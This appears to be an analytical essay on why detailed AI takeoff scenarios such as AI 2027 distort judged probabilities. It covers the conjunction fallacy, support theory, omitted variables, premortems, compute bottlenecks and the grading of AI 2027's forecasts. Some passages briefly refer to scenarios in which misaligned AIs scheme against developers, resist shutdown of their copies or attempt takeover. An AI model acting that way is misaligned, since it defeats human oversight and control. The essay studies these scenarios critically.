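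In a 2008 paper in *Climatic Change*, Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that past projections of energy use had been systematically overconfident and that scenarios with detailed storylines would probably make this worse. They reasoned that more detail makes a storyline seem more probable to most people and makes it harder for them to imagine other routes to the same outcome. A set of vivid stories can then narrow the range of futures that readers take seriously, even though planners meant to widen it.

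Researchers still disagree about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, judged that "the jury is still out" and suggested combining scenarios with conditional probabilities, which hold only if certain things happen first. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) argues that climate scenarios almost never come with probabilities, and that this strongly limits their use. Among planners, Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, compares the case for treating every scenario as equally likely with the case for probabilities that openly include imagination and expert judgment.

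Whether or not planners should publish probabilities, they have to make some judgments about likelihood. Wack's team called three developments in its B family of scenarios "miracles" because it thought them very unlikely, and by 1973 it had ruled out a future without an oil shock.

### What each added step costs

If a story needs ten things to happen, and each has a 90% chance regardless of the others, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 80% each, it is about 11%. A story can therefore be unlikely even when every step in it is convincing.

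| Chance of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

Steps in a real story are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research turns out to be easy to automate. If it is easy, each of ten steps has a 95% chance of happening, and if it is hard, each has a 35% chance, with the steps otherwise independent. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, since 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.8. But all ten happen together about 45% of the time, because they tend to succeed or fail as a group. If one hidden factor completely determined all ten, they would happen together 80% of the time. One step can also make another less likely. For example, a frightening lab result may make a government crackdown more likely. The chance of the whole story can then fall below the 11% it would have if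 the steps were independent, even to zero.

This defence applies only if the 80% is each step's chance on its own. If the writer means that each step has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the figures already include the dependence and the whole story has an 11% chance. When a story is written one period at a time, as *AI 2027* was, its probabilities are naturally of this conditional kind.

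Choosing the most likely next step each time may not produce the most likely complete story. Suppose a government has a 45% chance of regulating AI and a 55% chance of leaving it alone. If it regulates, there is a 90% chance that development continues slowly under one set of rules. If it doesn't, five outcomes are equally likely. A writer who follows the more likely branch, no regulation, ends up with a story that has an 11% chance (0.55 ÷ 5) and misses one with a chance of about 40% (0.45 × 0.9).

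### When more detail seems more likely

Adding a condition can never make an event more probable, because every case in which two things happen is also a case in which the first one happens. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often get this wrong. Their best-known example was Linda, a fictional 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. They called this error the conjunction fallacy.

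A second experiment is closer to scenario writing. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but the estimate for them was more than three times as high, apparently because the invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension.

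Some psychologists objected that people were not making a mistake about probability, because a student who saw "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" might take it to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated this, and in one version they wrote that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The share choosing the more detailed answer fell, but only to 57%. The objection doesn't apply to the Istanbul experiment, because nobody there saw both statements.

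Asking for counts instead of percentages makes people much less likely to rate a detailed event as more common than a broader one that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. Psychologists such as Gerd Gigerenzer have since argued that people reason much better about counts than about the chance of a single event. To avoid this error, a scenario writer could ask readers to imagine 100 possible histories of the next ten years and say in how many of them humans lose control of AI, and in how many of those an oversight committee first votes 6–4 to carry on.

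### Why readers miss the gaps

A story can also mislead through what it leaves out, as a 1978 experiment shows. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to list the ways a system can fail, for a car that wouldn't start. The full tree had six named branches, with examples under each, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

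Other participants got the same tree with three of the named branches removed. They should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems", since leaving ignition faults off the tree doesn't make them less common. The table gives the average estimates, in failures per 100.

| Branch | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | cut |
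| Starting system | 19.5 | cut | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | cut |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | cut | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | cut |
| Vandalism and mischief | 5.1 | cut | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

In the first pruned tree, the missing branches accounted for 39 failures in every 100. People who saw that tree raised their estimate for "all other problems" by only about 6 per 100 and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Participants did better when asked to think about how complete the tree was, but they still underestimated what was missing, as did experienced car mechanics.

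Later researchers disputed the explanation. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that some participants had assigned the missing causes to other branches rather than forgotten them. If the tree has no branch for the starting system, for example, a participant may reasonably count a corroded starter cable as a battery problem. J. Edward Russo and Karen Kolzow compared several explanations in 1994 and concluded that the main cause was that missing problems did not come to mind, though vague categories contributed. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed in 2005 that people begin by giving each branch an equal share, then adjust too little. Each branch would start at about 14% in a tree with seven branches and at 25% in a tree with four. If so, the answers for the full tree are not a neutral standard either, because a different set of seven branches would have produced different answers.

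All three explanations matter for takeoff narratives. Readers of a story without a war over Taiwan may not think of one. They may think of it but treat it only as a chip shortage, which the story does cover, and so overlook that a war could also end cooperation between governments. Or they may give each ending in the story a fair share of the probability, which in *AI 2027* would leave little for anything other than "race" and "slowdown".

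### Support theory

In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler built these findings into a general account, support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence and reasons that come to mind. If A and B are rival descriptions and one of them must be true, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

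where s is support. If A can happen in two separate ways, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

So spelling out the ways in which something could happen tends to increase its support, even though the event is the same.

If the claim that humans will lose control of AI by 2035 has a support of 2, and the claim that they won't has a support of 6, the judged probability of losing control is 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%. A reader then learns of three separate routes to losing control: an AI that schemes against its developer, a stolen model that escapes its new owners, and a gradual handover to AI advisers. If their support is 1.5, 1 and 1.5, the total is 4 and the judged probability rises to 4 / (4 + 6), or 40%. If a second writer then describes how people might keep control, through early warnings, treaties and stronger oversight, and this raises the support for that side from 6 to 12, the judged probability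 falls back to 4 / (4 + 12), or 25%.

Tversky and Koehler tested the idea on 120 Stanford students. Students who estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes gave an average of 58%. Others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53% when students estimated accidents, homicide and other causes separately. About 92% of deaths had natural causes and 8% had unnatural ones, so listing specific causes made the estimate for natural deaths more accurate and the estimate for unnatural deaths less accurate.

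Detail can also make an event seem less likely. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from disease, because the examples were atypical and drew attention away from more common causes of death. Detail in a takeoff scenario can have the same effect. Readers who doubt the biological weapons in *AI 2027*'s race ending may doubt the whole ending. Eli Lifland told AXRP that the *AI 2027* team thinks the outcome is overdetermined by then, since untrustworthy AIs are already running everything, and that the weapons are only the mechanism the team chose to describe.

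### What the date 2027 meant

The most prominent detail in *AI 2027* is its date, which people have interpreted in different ways. A forecaster's most likely year for an event can differ from their median, the point by which they think there is an even chance that it will have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, then 15% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and smaller chances after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2030, and there is an 85% chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027.

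Long delays are easier to imagine than very early arrivals, so a story in which each step takes its most likely time tends to be too fast. If each of five independent steps has a 60% chance of taking four months and a 40% chance of taking a year, such a story takes 20 months. The chance of finishing that quickly is about 8%, and the median total time is 36 months.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the two lead forecasters' past median forecasts for AGI.

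| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when work on the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The 2027 date stood for three different estimates. It began as Kokotajlo's median. When his median moved to 2028 in February 2025, the team kept 2027 as the most likely year instead. Scott Alexander admitted in *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, that one reason was that it "would be annoying to change". Alexander's own median was later, and he suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. Lifland told AXRP that shifting the story by a year, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have required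 a lot of rewriting.

Readers who had seen only the title could not have known this. When the forecasters published a new model at the end of 2025, several news outlets reported that they had postponed the end of the world. The magazine *Inc* said the expert had predicted that AI "Would End Humanity in 2027", but in the scenario humanity survives until 2030.

In their clarification of 27 January 2026, Lifland and colleagues identified three errors in articles about their forecasts. Some articles wrongly implied that the team had ever been confident about 2027. Some exaggerated the change in Kokotajlo's forecast by comparing the new median with 2027, the old most likely year. His median moved by roughly two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, but this comparison makes the move look like three and a half. Others attributed the default dates on the new model's website to Kokotajlo,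 although they came from Lifland's assumptions. The team changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

The journalists made real mistakes, but the team's presentation made them likely. Lifland and colleagues concede that they had not reported their old medians, or their new most likely years, very prominently. The original *AI 2027* explained the difference between a median and a most likely year in a footnote, and the note in its foreword came more than seven months after publication. By then readers had seen a year in the title, a month at the head of each episode and a count of AI copies for September 2027. A correct statement of uncertainty in small print has little support, in Tversky and Koehler's sense, compared with that much detail.

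The forecasts have also moved to earlier dates. The AI Futures Project (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Readers who took the January headlines as a retreat from the whole idea would have been misled about that too.

### One story for many

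The best reply to the point that added detail makes a scenario less probable is that a scenario should be read as representing a family of similar paths, not as a prediction of one exact path. Any complete history of the next five years, including the one that happens, would have looked extremely unlikely in advance, so the probability that matters is the whole family's. If a thousand possible paths each have a 0.1% chance and 400 of them end with humans losing control, that ending has a 40% chance, even though a scenario describing any one of them is almost certainly false.

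Lifland's account of how the team worked fits this reply. The team tried to say what they thought most likely on the main questions, such as whether AIs would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved, and then filled in details they knew to be improbable. Lifland put the specific goals they gave the misaligned AI at perhaps 10% or 20%. Choosing the most likely goal without first deciding whether the AI would be misaligned would have been misleading. Suppose AIs have a 40% chance of wanting what their makers intended and a 60% chance of wanting something else, divided equally among four kinds of goal at 15% each. The intended goal is then the most likely single one, but the AI will probably have a different goal.

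The team also tried to include some surprises, even though each one was unlikely. Lifland thinks it should probably have included more, but expected critics to seize on whichever ones it chose. In the scenario, the AI Futures Project describes its story as "one of many possible futures". According to Lifland, it added the second ending partly because a single ending might have made the team look more certain than it was.

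Alexander's "80th percentile" label shows why this reply needs care. A family needs limits, or every outcome belongs to it. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, suggested limits based on the approximate date of superhuman AI, the way progress accelerates, and roughly how many strange things happen. Lifland called this "pretty right". These features are much easier to defend than a 6–4 vote, but their probabilities still multiply. If each has a 70% chance given the ones before, the family has about a 34% chance (0.7³). Adding misalignment and a failure to stop in time, each also at 70%, lowers it to about 17%.

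The limits are also less certain later in the story. In the tabletop exercises based on *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project starts players in April 2027 because it feels this is the last period that is "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, major governments may consider extreme moves. The race and slowdown endings come after this point, so the family reply is a stronger defence of the first half of the story than of the second.

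The reply also implies that a variable is decisive only if a plausible value would move the path to a different family of scenarios, as a blockade of Taiwan might, and not just change the size of a vote. If the writers don't say beforehand which features the family must share, their supporters can count any year of rapid progress as a success, and their critics can count any wrong detail as a failure.

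## How to look for a missing variable in advance

Authors who have said which features their scenario depends on can look for a variable that would undermine one of them, and this is easiest before publication. Soldiers, intelligence analysts and project managers have long had to find the gaps in their own plans, and their methods need little adjustment to work on scenarios. Most of these methods work only if a participant knows about the missing variable or can be prompted to think of it.

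### Comparing lists from separate teams

Two or more teams can each list the drivers they think matter, without seeing one another's lists. When only one team names a driver, it asks the others whether they rejected that driver, counted it under another heading or never thought of it. If a team never thought of it, the teams can ask whether some plausible value of the driver would change the scenario's ending.

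The overlap between the lists also gives a rough idea of how much both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, putting them back, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. Software engineers have borrowed the method to estimate how many bugs their reviewers overlooked. Suppose one team lists 20 drivers, another lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, which suggests that its list covers about half of all the drivers, so the total would be about 30. The two lists contain 25 different drivers, which leaves about 5 that neither team named.

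This estimate is reliable only if the teams are independent. Suppose they have read the same papers and talked to the same people, and 14 drivers overlap instead of 10. The estimated total is then about 21 (20 × 15 ÷ 14), and the two lists already contain 21 between them, so the teams would conclude they had missed almost nothing. Several of the groups that have published AI scenarios consulted the same people, so the drivers they have in common are weak evidence that their lists are complete.

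Language models create a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues used three of them to draft most of their RAND review, with people directing, checking and revising the text. Two scenario teams that asked the same model for a list of drivers would probably get similar lists, with similar gaps.

### Varying each fixed condition

A team can also list everything its own story holds constant, including unstated assumptions. For each item, the team picks the lowest and highest plausible values, rewrites the story from the first point where each value would make a difference, and notes whether the ending or the recommended decision changes.

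In takeoff narratives, the obvious condition to try is the relationship between labour and computing power ("compute") in AI research. AIs can supply huge amounts of labour, but researchers also need compute for experiments, and that requires chips and data centres. An author who multiplies the labour and speeds up research in proportion has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that labour can replace compute.

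Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Suppose that labour and compute have equal weight and that σ stays the same whatever their quantities. Research speed is then

speed = ((C^r + L^r) / 2)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

C and L are the amounts of compute and labour, and both start at 1. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so its limit, √(C × L), replaces it.

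Suppose labour increases 50-fold while compute stays the same. If the two are perfect substitutes, σ is infinite, r is 1 and the speed is the ordinary average of 1 and 50, which is 25.5. At σ = 1, the speed is √50, or about 7.1. At σ = 0.5, r is −1 and the speed is 2 ÷ (1 + 1/50), or just under 2.

| Elasticity (σ) | Research speed | Time for three years of progress | Ordinary research equal to a two-month lead |
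|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 25.5 times | 1.4 months | 51 months |
| 1 | 7.1 times | 5 months | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 18 months | 4 months |
| 0 | No change | 36 months | 2 months |

The last column matters for the argument over *AI 2027* and rival companies. A two-month lead makes a lab dominant if it is worth four years of ordinary research, but not if it is worth four months. At σ = 0.5, even infinite labour could only double the speed of research, because compute would still limit it.

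This is an illustration, not a forecast. In the example, labour jumps once, nobody builds more data centres, and ideas stay equally hard to find. The result also depends on the equal weights. At σ = 1, cutting labour's weight from a half to a fifth reduces the speed from 7.1 to 2.2.

An author and a critic can still use such a formula to find the value they need to argue about. Suppose humans lose control in a scenario because a lab makes three years of progress before a one-year government inspection ends. The lab has to work at least three times as fast as usual. With equal weights and 50 times the labour, it reaches that speed if σ is above about two-thirds.

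Current estimates fall on both sides of that figure. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the labs bought far more of it per employee. If they did so because compute could replace researchers, σ is about 2.6. But the best models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this by counting how many experiments a lab could run near the size of its largest models, their estimate fell to −0.1. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra labour alone achieves nothing.

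Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, and they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab in every year spent a third as much compute on research as on training. As they acknowledge, this implies that the number of large experiments never changed, which could make the lower estimate badly wrong. Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that labour replaces compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields suggest, so a shortage of compute may not slow an intelligence explosion until late. Since nobody can rule out either possibility, σ is a decisive variable in any scenario that depends on fast automated research and holds compute fixed.

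The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), built after *AI 2027* to forecast AI progress, includes compute. It divides a lab's compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running automated coders. At its median setting, coding labour and experiment compute are slight complements, with an elasticity of about 0.87. With that elasticity, 50 times the labour would give 5.3 times the speed in the simple formula above. The model also assumes diminishing returns to extra coders, so better coding AIs help less as experiments become the constraint.

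But in the model, AIs can get around the compute constraint by improving what the project calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste yields more progress from the same compute. The project's simulations range from a takeoff lasting months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more compute arrives. Readers can enter their own values on the project's website.

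The same variable can be decisive for one question and nearly irrelevant to another. *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that the total work of researchers who now produce eight times as much code has become about 2.8 times as valuable. The variable σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work. If the two are poor substitutes, the extra code is worth less, but researchers will also have moved time away from coding, so AI must have sped up each hour of coding by more than eight times to produce the observed output. These effects almost cancel. Assuming equal weights, the estimate is about 2.7 at σ = 0.5 and 2.9 at σ = 2. The elasticity matters much more in a scenario, because the writer starts from a guess about an input and works out the consequences, whereas METR starts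 from an observed output.

A team that varies one condition at a time can miss combinations, and it can vary only the conditions it has noticed. If it misjudges what is plausible, it may also test the wrong range.

### Assuming the opposite ending

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised for project managers in 2007, the leader asks the team to imagine that the plan has gone ahead and failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why, then they take turns reading out one reason each until they have none left. Junior staff can raise doubts without seeming disloyal, since the leader has asked for them. The method resembles Wright and Goodwin's backwards logic, which also starts from an extreme outcome and works back to its causes.

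For the race ending of *AI 2027*, the group would assume that it is 2031, Consensus-1 has tried to take over, and humans are still in charge. For the slowdown ending, it would assume that the committee voted to slow down and lost control anyway. A member might write that one AI informed on another, that an American rival overtook OpenBrain during the repairs, or that the other companies refused to merge. Critics raised versions of all three after publication.

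Klein supported the method by writing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He credited research by Deborah Mitchell, J. Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, but their 1989 paper, *Back to the Future*, supports a narrower claim. They asked people to explain events that were set in the past or the future and that were either certain or uncertain. People gave longer explanations for events they took as certain, with a larger share of concrete episodes, while setting the event in the past or the future made little difference. A second experiment suggested that certainty changed the kind of explanation people chose, not just how long they spent on it. Mitchell and her colleagues did not test whether the reasons were correct.

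A facilitator running a premortem should say "this happened", not "this might happen", and need not worry much about the imagined date. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if the team was overconfident, but the experiment can't show whether the participants found the plan's real weaknesses.

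A premortem is good for bringing out what some members know but haven't said, though it cannot supply a cause nobody in the group could think of. A vivid explanation of failure may make that failure seem too likely, so a team should explain each ending's failure with equal care and estimate probabilities separately.

### Playing the actors

In a tabletop exercise, people play the companies, governments and AIs in a draft scenario. An umpire describes the starting situation and gives each player goals. In each round, the players say what they do over the next few months and the umpire decides what happens. Somebody records each move that is not in the draft.

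The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them, but an opponent can think of some of them. The AI Futures Project says it runs its own exercises for a related reason. Because each player pursues the interests of one role, the resulting story is roughly in equilibrium, meaning no actor has overlooked a move that would obviously serve it better. An author who writes every part tends to have characters do what the plot needs. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-4 lets the committee cut the link between its copies, but a player told to keep Agent-4 running would probably have tried to prevent that.

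The organisers of a war game can still rule out an inconvenient discovery. In 2002 the US military staged Millennium Challenge, a war game against a fictional adversary in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who played the adversary, sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then attacked the fleet with a mass of missiles and small boats. He sank 16 ships in the simulation. The organisers refloated them and restricted what he could do for the rest of the game, which removed a decisive variable they had found, the adversary's refusal to use radios.

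Players can reveal only what the actors on the roster might do, so the umpire has to introduce events such as an earthquake or a faulty batch of chips. Players may also misjudge their roles, especially if an AI researcher in California is playing a Chinese minister. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected to the equilibrium idea, arguing that a leader's ego mattered more than national interest in the case of American tariffs. A player who is told only to pursue the country's interests will not reproduce such behavior.

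### Leaving room for causes nobody listed

Even after these steps, a team will have missed something, so it can reserve some probability for futures driven by a cause not on its list. It should choose that amount before writing the scenarios, using any record it has of how often similar plans failed for unforeseen reasons, and then divide the rest among the futures it can describe. People who start with the list reserve too little. In the fault-tree experiment, participants gave "all other problems" only a slightly higher figure when half the named causes were left out.

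The probability a government sets aside for unlisted causes can change which plan is better. Suppose a plan tailored to its published scenarios gains 10 points if one of them comes true and loses 10 if none does, while general preparations, such as better emergency powers and more trained staff, gain 4 either way. If the government sets aside 10% for unlisted causes, the tailored plan is worth 8 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10). At 40% it is worth only 2. The tailored plan is better below 30%, and general preparations are better above it.

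In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project adjusted the AI Futures Model's forecasts to allow for what the model might be missing. With his settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for full automation of coding. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and for data shortages, which it ignores. He had made a similar adjustment to the forecast from the model behind *AI 2027*, moving it from December 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had. He adjusted the takeoff forecast to be faster, however, raising the chance of superintelligence within three years of automated coding from 43% to 60%, largely because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and manufacturing chips.

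Lifland reasonably expects unknown factors to cause delay, since a model that works on paper usually runs into obstacles in practice. But the team's forecasts moved earlier during 2026, so an allowance for unknown factors should widen the range in both directions, even if it mostly moves the median later.

The forecasters later found one of the factors they had missed. Their model had assumed that every new algorithm improves the AIs immediately, but a lab first has to train a new AI with it. Including the training time made takeoff somewhat slower. One of the forecasters reasoned that real research probably contains other delays like this, and gave takeoff a minimum length of six months in a quarter of the simulations. That minimum allows for delays nobody has identified, but it gives a policymaker nothing specific to prepare for.

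### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed that people who recommend AI policies should test each one by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. It calls this scenario scrutiny, as distinct from scenario planning, which explores many futures instead of checking one plan. It advises writers to keep asking "what happens next?" and "is the world in equilibrium?", and to consider what would follow if a convenient assumption failed. Its examples include a chief executive who secretly wants to be a dictator, and advanced AI that arrives later than expected, which gives China time to build its own chip supply.

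The project applies the method to the advice that governments should retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, as they have in earlier technological changes. A writer who accepts that AI can do all office work has to describe where the displaced workers go, whether there are enough manual jobs for them, and how long automated researchers take to develop robots that can do those jobs too. The retraining proposal had left out robotics. Similarly, the writer Gwern asks people who want America to reach human-level AI a year before China what America would do in that year.

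The best example is the project's own early draft of the scenario that became *Plan A*. The authors wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They realised that neither country could reliably check whether the other had stopped, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the scenario, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", and changed their policy priorities to match. The draft had implicitly treated verification technology, a decisive variable, as fixed, and they noticed this because they had to write the negotiations.

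This suggests that scenario scrutiny helps authors find what a particular ending requires. It is less likely to reveal events that would prevent that ending, because authors choose the path themselves and have less reason to think of such events. The project therefore invites outside reviewers and readers to criticize the story, which again requires people who know different things.

The project acknowledges four drawbacks. Readers can get stuck on details because they can't tell from a story which parts the author is confident in, and including probabilities is awkward ("Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI"). A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles. Writing one may make the author feel more certain while still confused about the parts the story skips. Perhaps the greatest drawback, according to the project, is that authors may become too attached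 to one future, even though their best guess may still be unlikely. The project recommends looking for policies that work in many plausible worlds and writing several scenarios.

The project treats a workable story as a minimum requirement, comparing it to the blueprint a building firm submits with a bid. But that rule can reject good policies, because a law that helps in many futures without being decisive in any of them may never produce a convincing story. The project partly accepts this, saying that the method suits grand plans better than small improvements.

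### Trying a search on the past

Researchers can test a search method with a hindcast, in which they start it from a past date and see whether it yields what happened next. Abdelwahed and colleagues did this with Polyscene, a program they described in October 2026. An analyst specifies the actors, what each wants, and what each can do and under what conditions. The program searches all chains of events up to a chosen length, rejects those in which an actor has no motive or the events are unconnected, and returns one story for each distinct ending.

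One test of Polyscene covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The researchers defined 65 kinds of action and used news data to set the countries' relations as of 1 January 2021. With at most five events per story, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war in at least one scenario. Three of those pairs had fought by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine had not, and neither had Russia and the United States. No war had broken out between any of the other ten pairs.

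Five of the 15 pairs picked at random would include all three wars about 2% of the time. But the starting data already marked seven pairs as hostile or tense, and all three wars came from those seven. Five picked at random from the seven would include all three wars 29% of the time. Most of the information was therefore in the starting data, and it is hard to tell how much the search added.

The routes to war were less accurate. In Polyscene's story, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support against Russia before Russia invades, but in reality Iran supplied Russia with drones. The five-event limit also kept the Russia–Ukraine war and the Iran–US war out of the same story, though both were under way in June 2025. Polyscene produced a story with both wars when the researchers allowed seven events.

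A second test concerned a European manufacturer that relied on shipping routes, including the Suez Canal, for parts from Asia. Polyscene varied whether the canal was closed, whether container ships took another route and whether the manufacturer stopped a production line. It produced a story that ends with the canal closed and ships diverted, as happened when the *Ever Given* ran aground in March 2021. Abdelwahed and colleagues don't count this as a success, because they had used the grounding to set the program's thresholds. They do count the diversion of ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023. Polyscene reached that ending through a blocked canal that the authorities later cleared. The real cause was attacks on ships, which were also among Polyscene's possible events.

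The model missed the production stops of January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted work at European plants. Stopped production lines were one of its three drivers, so the variable had not been omitted. But in the model a line stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from spare stock, so five events are too few to reach a stop. Allowing seven events did not change the number of endings for Suez, which stayed at three. A workshop could make the same mistake by listing a factor and then ending every story before the factor had time to matter.

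Another miss was a true omission. During the Panama Canal drought, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across the country by rail. The railway was not in Polyscene's inputs, so no search, however long, could have found this option.

The researchers present the results as an illustration, not a standalone test. They chose the countries, routes and rules after the events happened, although they used pre-2021 sources for the shipping rules. Polyscene also listed several endings that did not occur. This is not a flaw in a set of scenarios, but a program that lists enough endings will eventually include the right one.

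### Evidence from intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies teach several of these methods, including premortems and checks of key assumptions, as "structured analytic techniques". In a 2016 RAND study, Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce found that American agencies had made little systematic effort to evaluate them. In a small sample of intelligence reports, those that used the techniques considered a broader range of possible outcomes. This is encouraging for finding missing variables, though a broader range is not necessarily more accurate.

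In a 2018 study, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested how accurately 50 intelligence analysts estimated probabilities. Half had just been trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with every rival explanation. The trained analysts judged the usefulness of evidence better than the untrained ones, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Both groups gave a possibility a higher total probability when the researchers split it into parts, as support theory predicts. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities so that they added up properly and then averaging them across people reduced the error by 61%. The researchers supplied the possible answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well analysts find new ones. It does suggest that a team should not expect more accurate probabilities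 just because it followed a procedure.

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI labs share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. People who read the same blogs may come up with the same few reasons for failure in a premortem, and in a tabletop exercise they will play China's leader with the same picture of China in mind. The RAND team recommends bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers who study complex systems, and paying independent groups to attack the assumptions of influential models.

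Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. But the main disputes in their review are all about factors that these forecasters already discuss. Outsiders are more likely to add a new variable, as a hydrologist might have done for the regional government that overlooked its river.

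## What graded predictions reveal

Critics can argue that a scenario omits something decisive, but they can't check until its dates arrive. *AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because the AI Futures Project put dates and figures on benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and much else. The forecasters have since graded it twice, each time by estimating how fast real events are progressing compared with the scenario's timeline.

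### The pace multiplier

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that real progress is matching the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. This is different from the multiplier within the scenario, which measures how much OpenBrain's AIs speed up research.

In the story, for example, a leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October. The milestone came about three months after the April 2025 publication date in the story and six or seven months after it in reality, so the multiplier is a little under a half. Lifland mentioned in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that the published score for valuation was 44%.

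The forecasters graded 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. They averaged across categories of prediction so that compute would not dominate the result. This gave 58% to 66%, which they reported as "roughly 65%". Without this grouping, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%.

They then stretched the scenario's timeline. In *AI 2027*, takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly in the coming years, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

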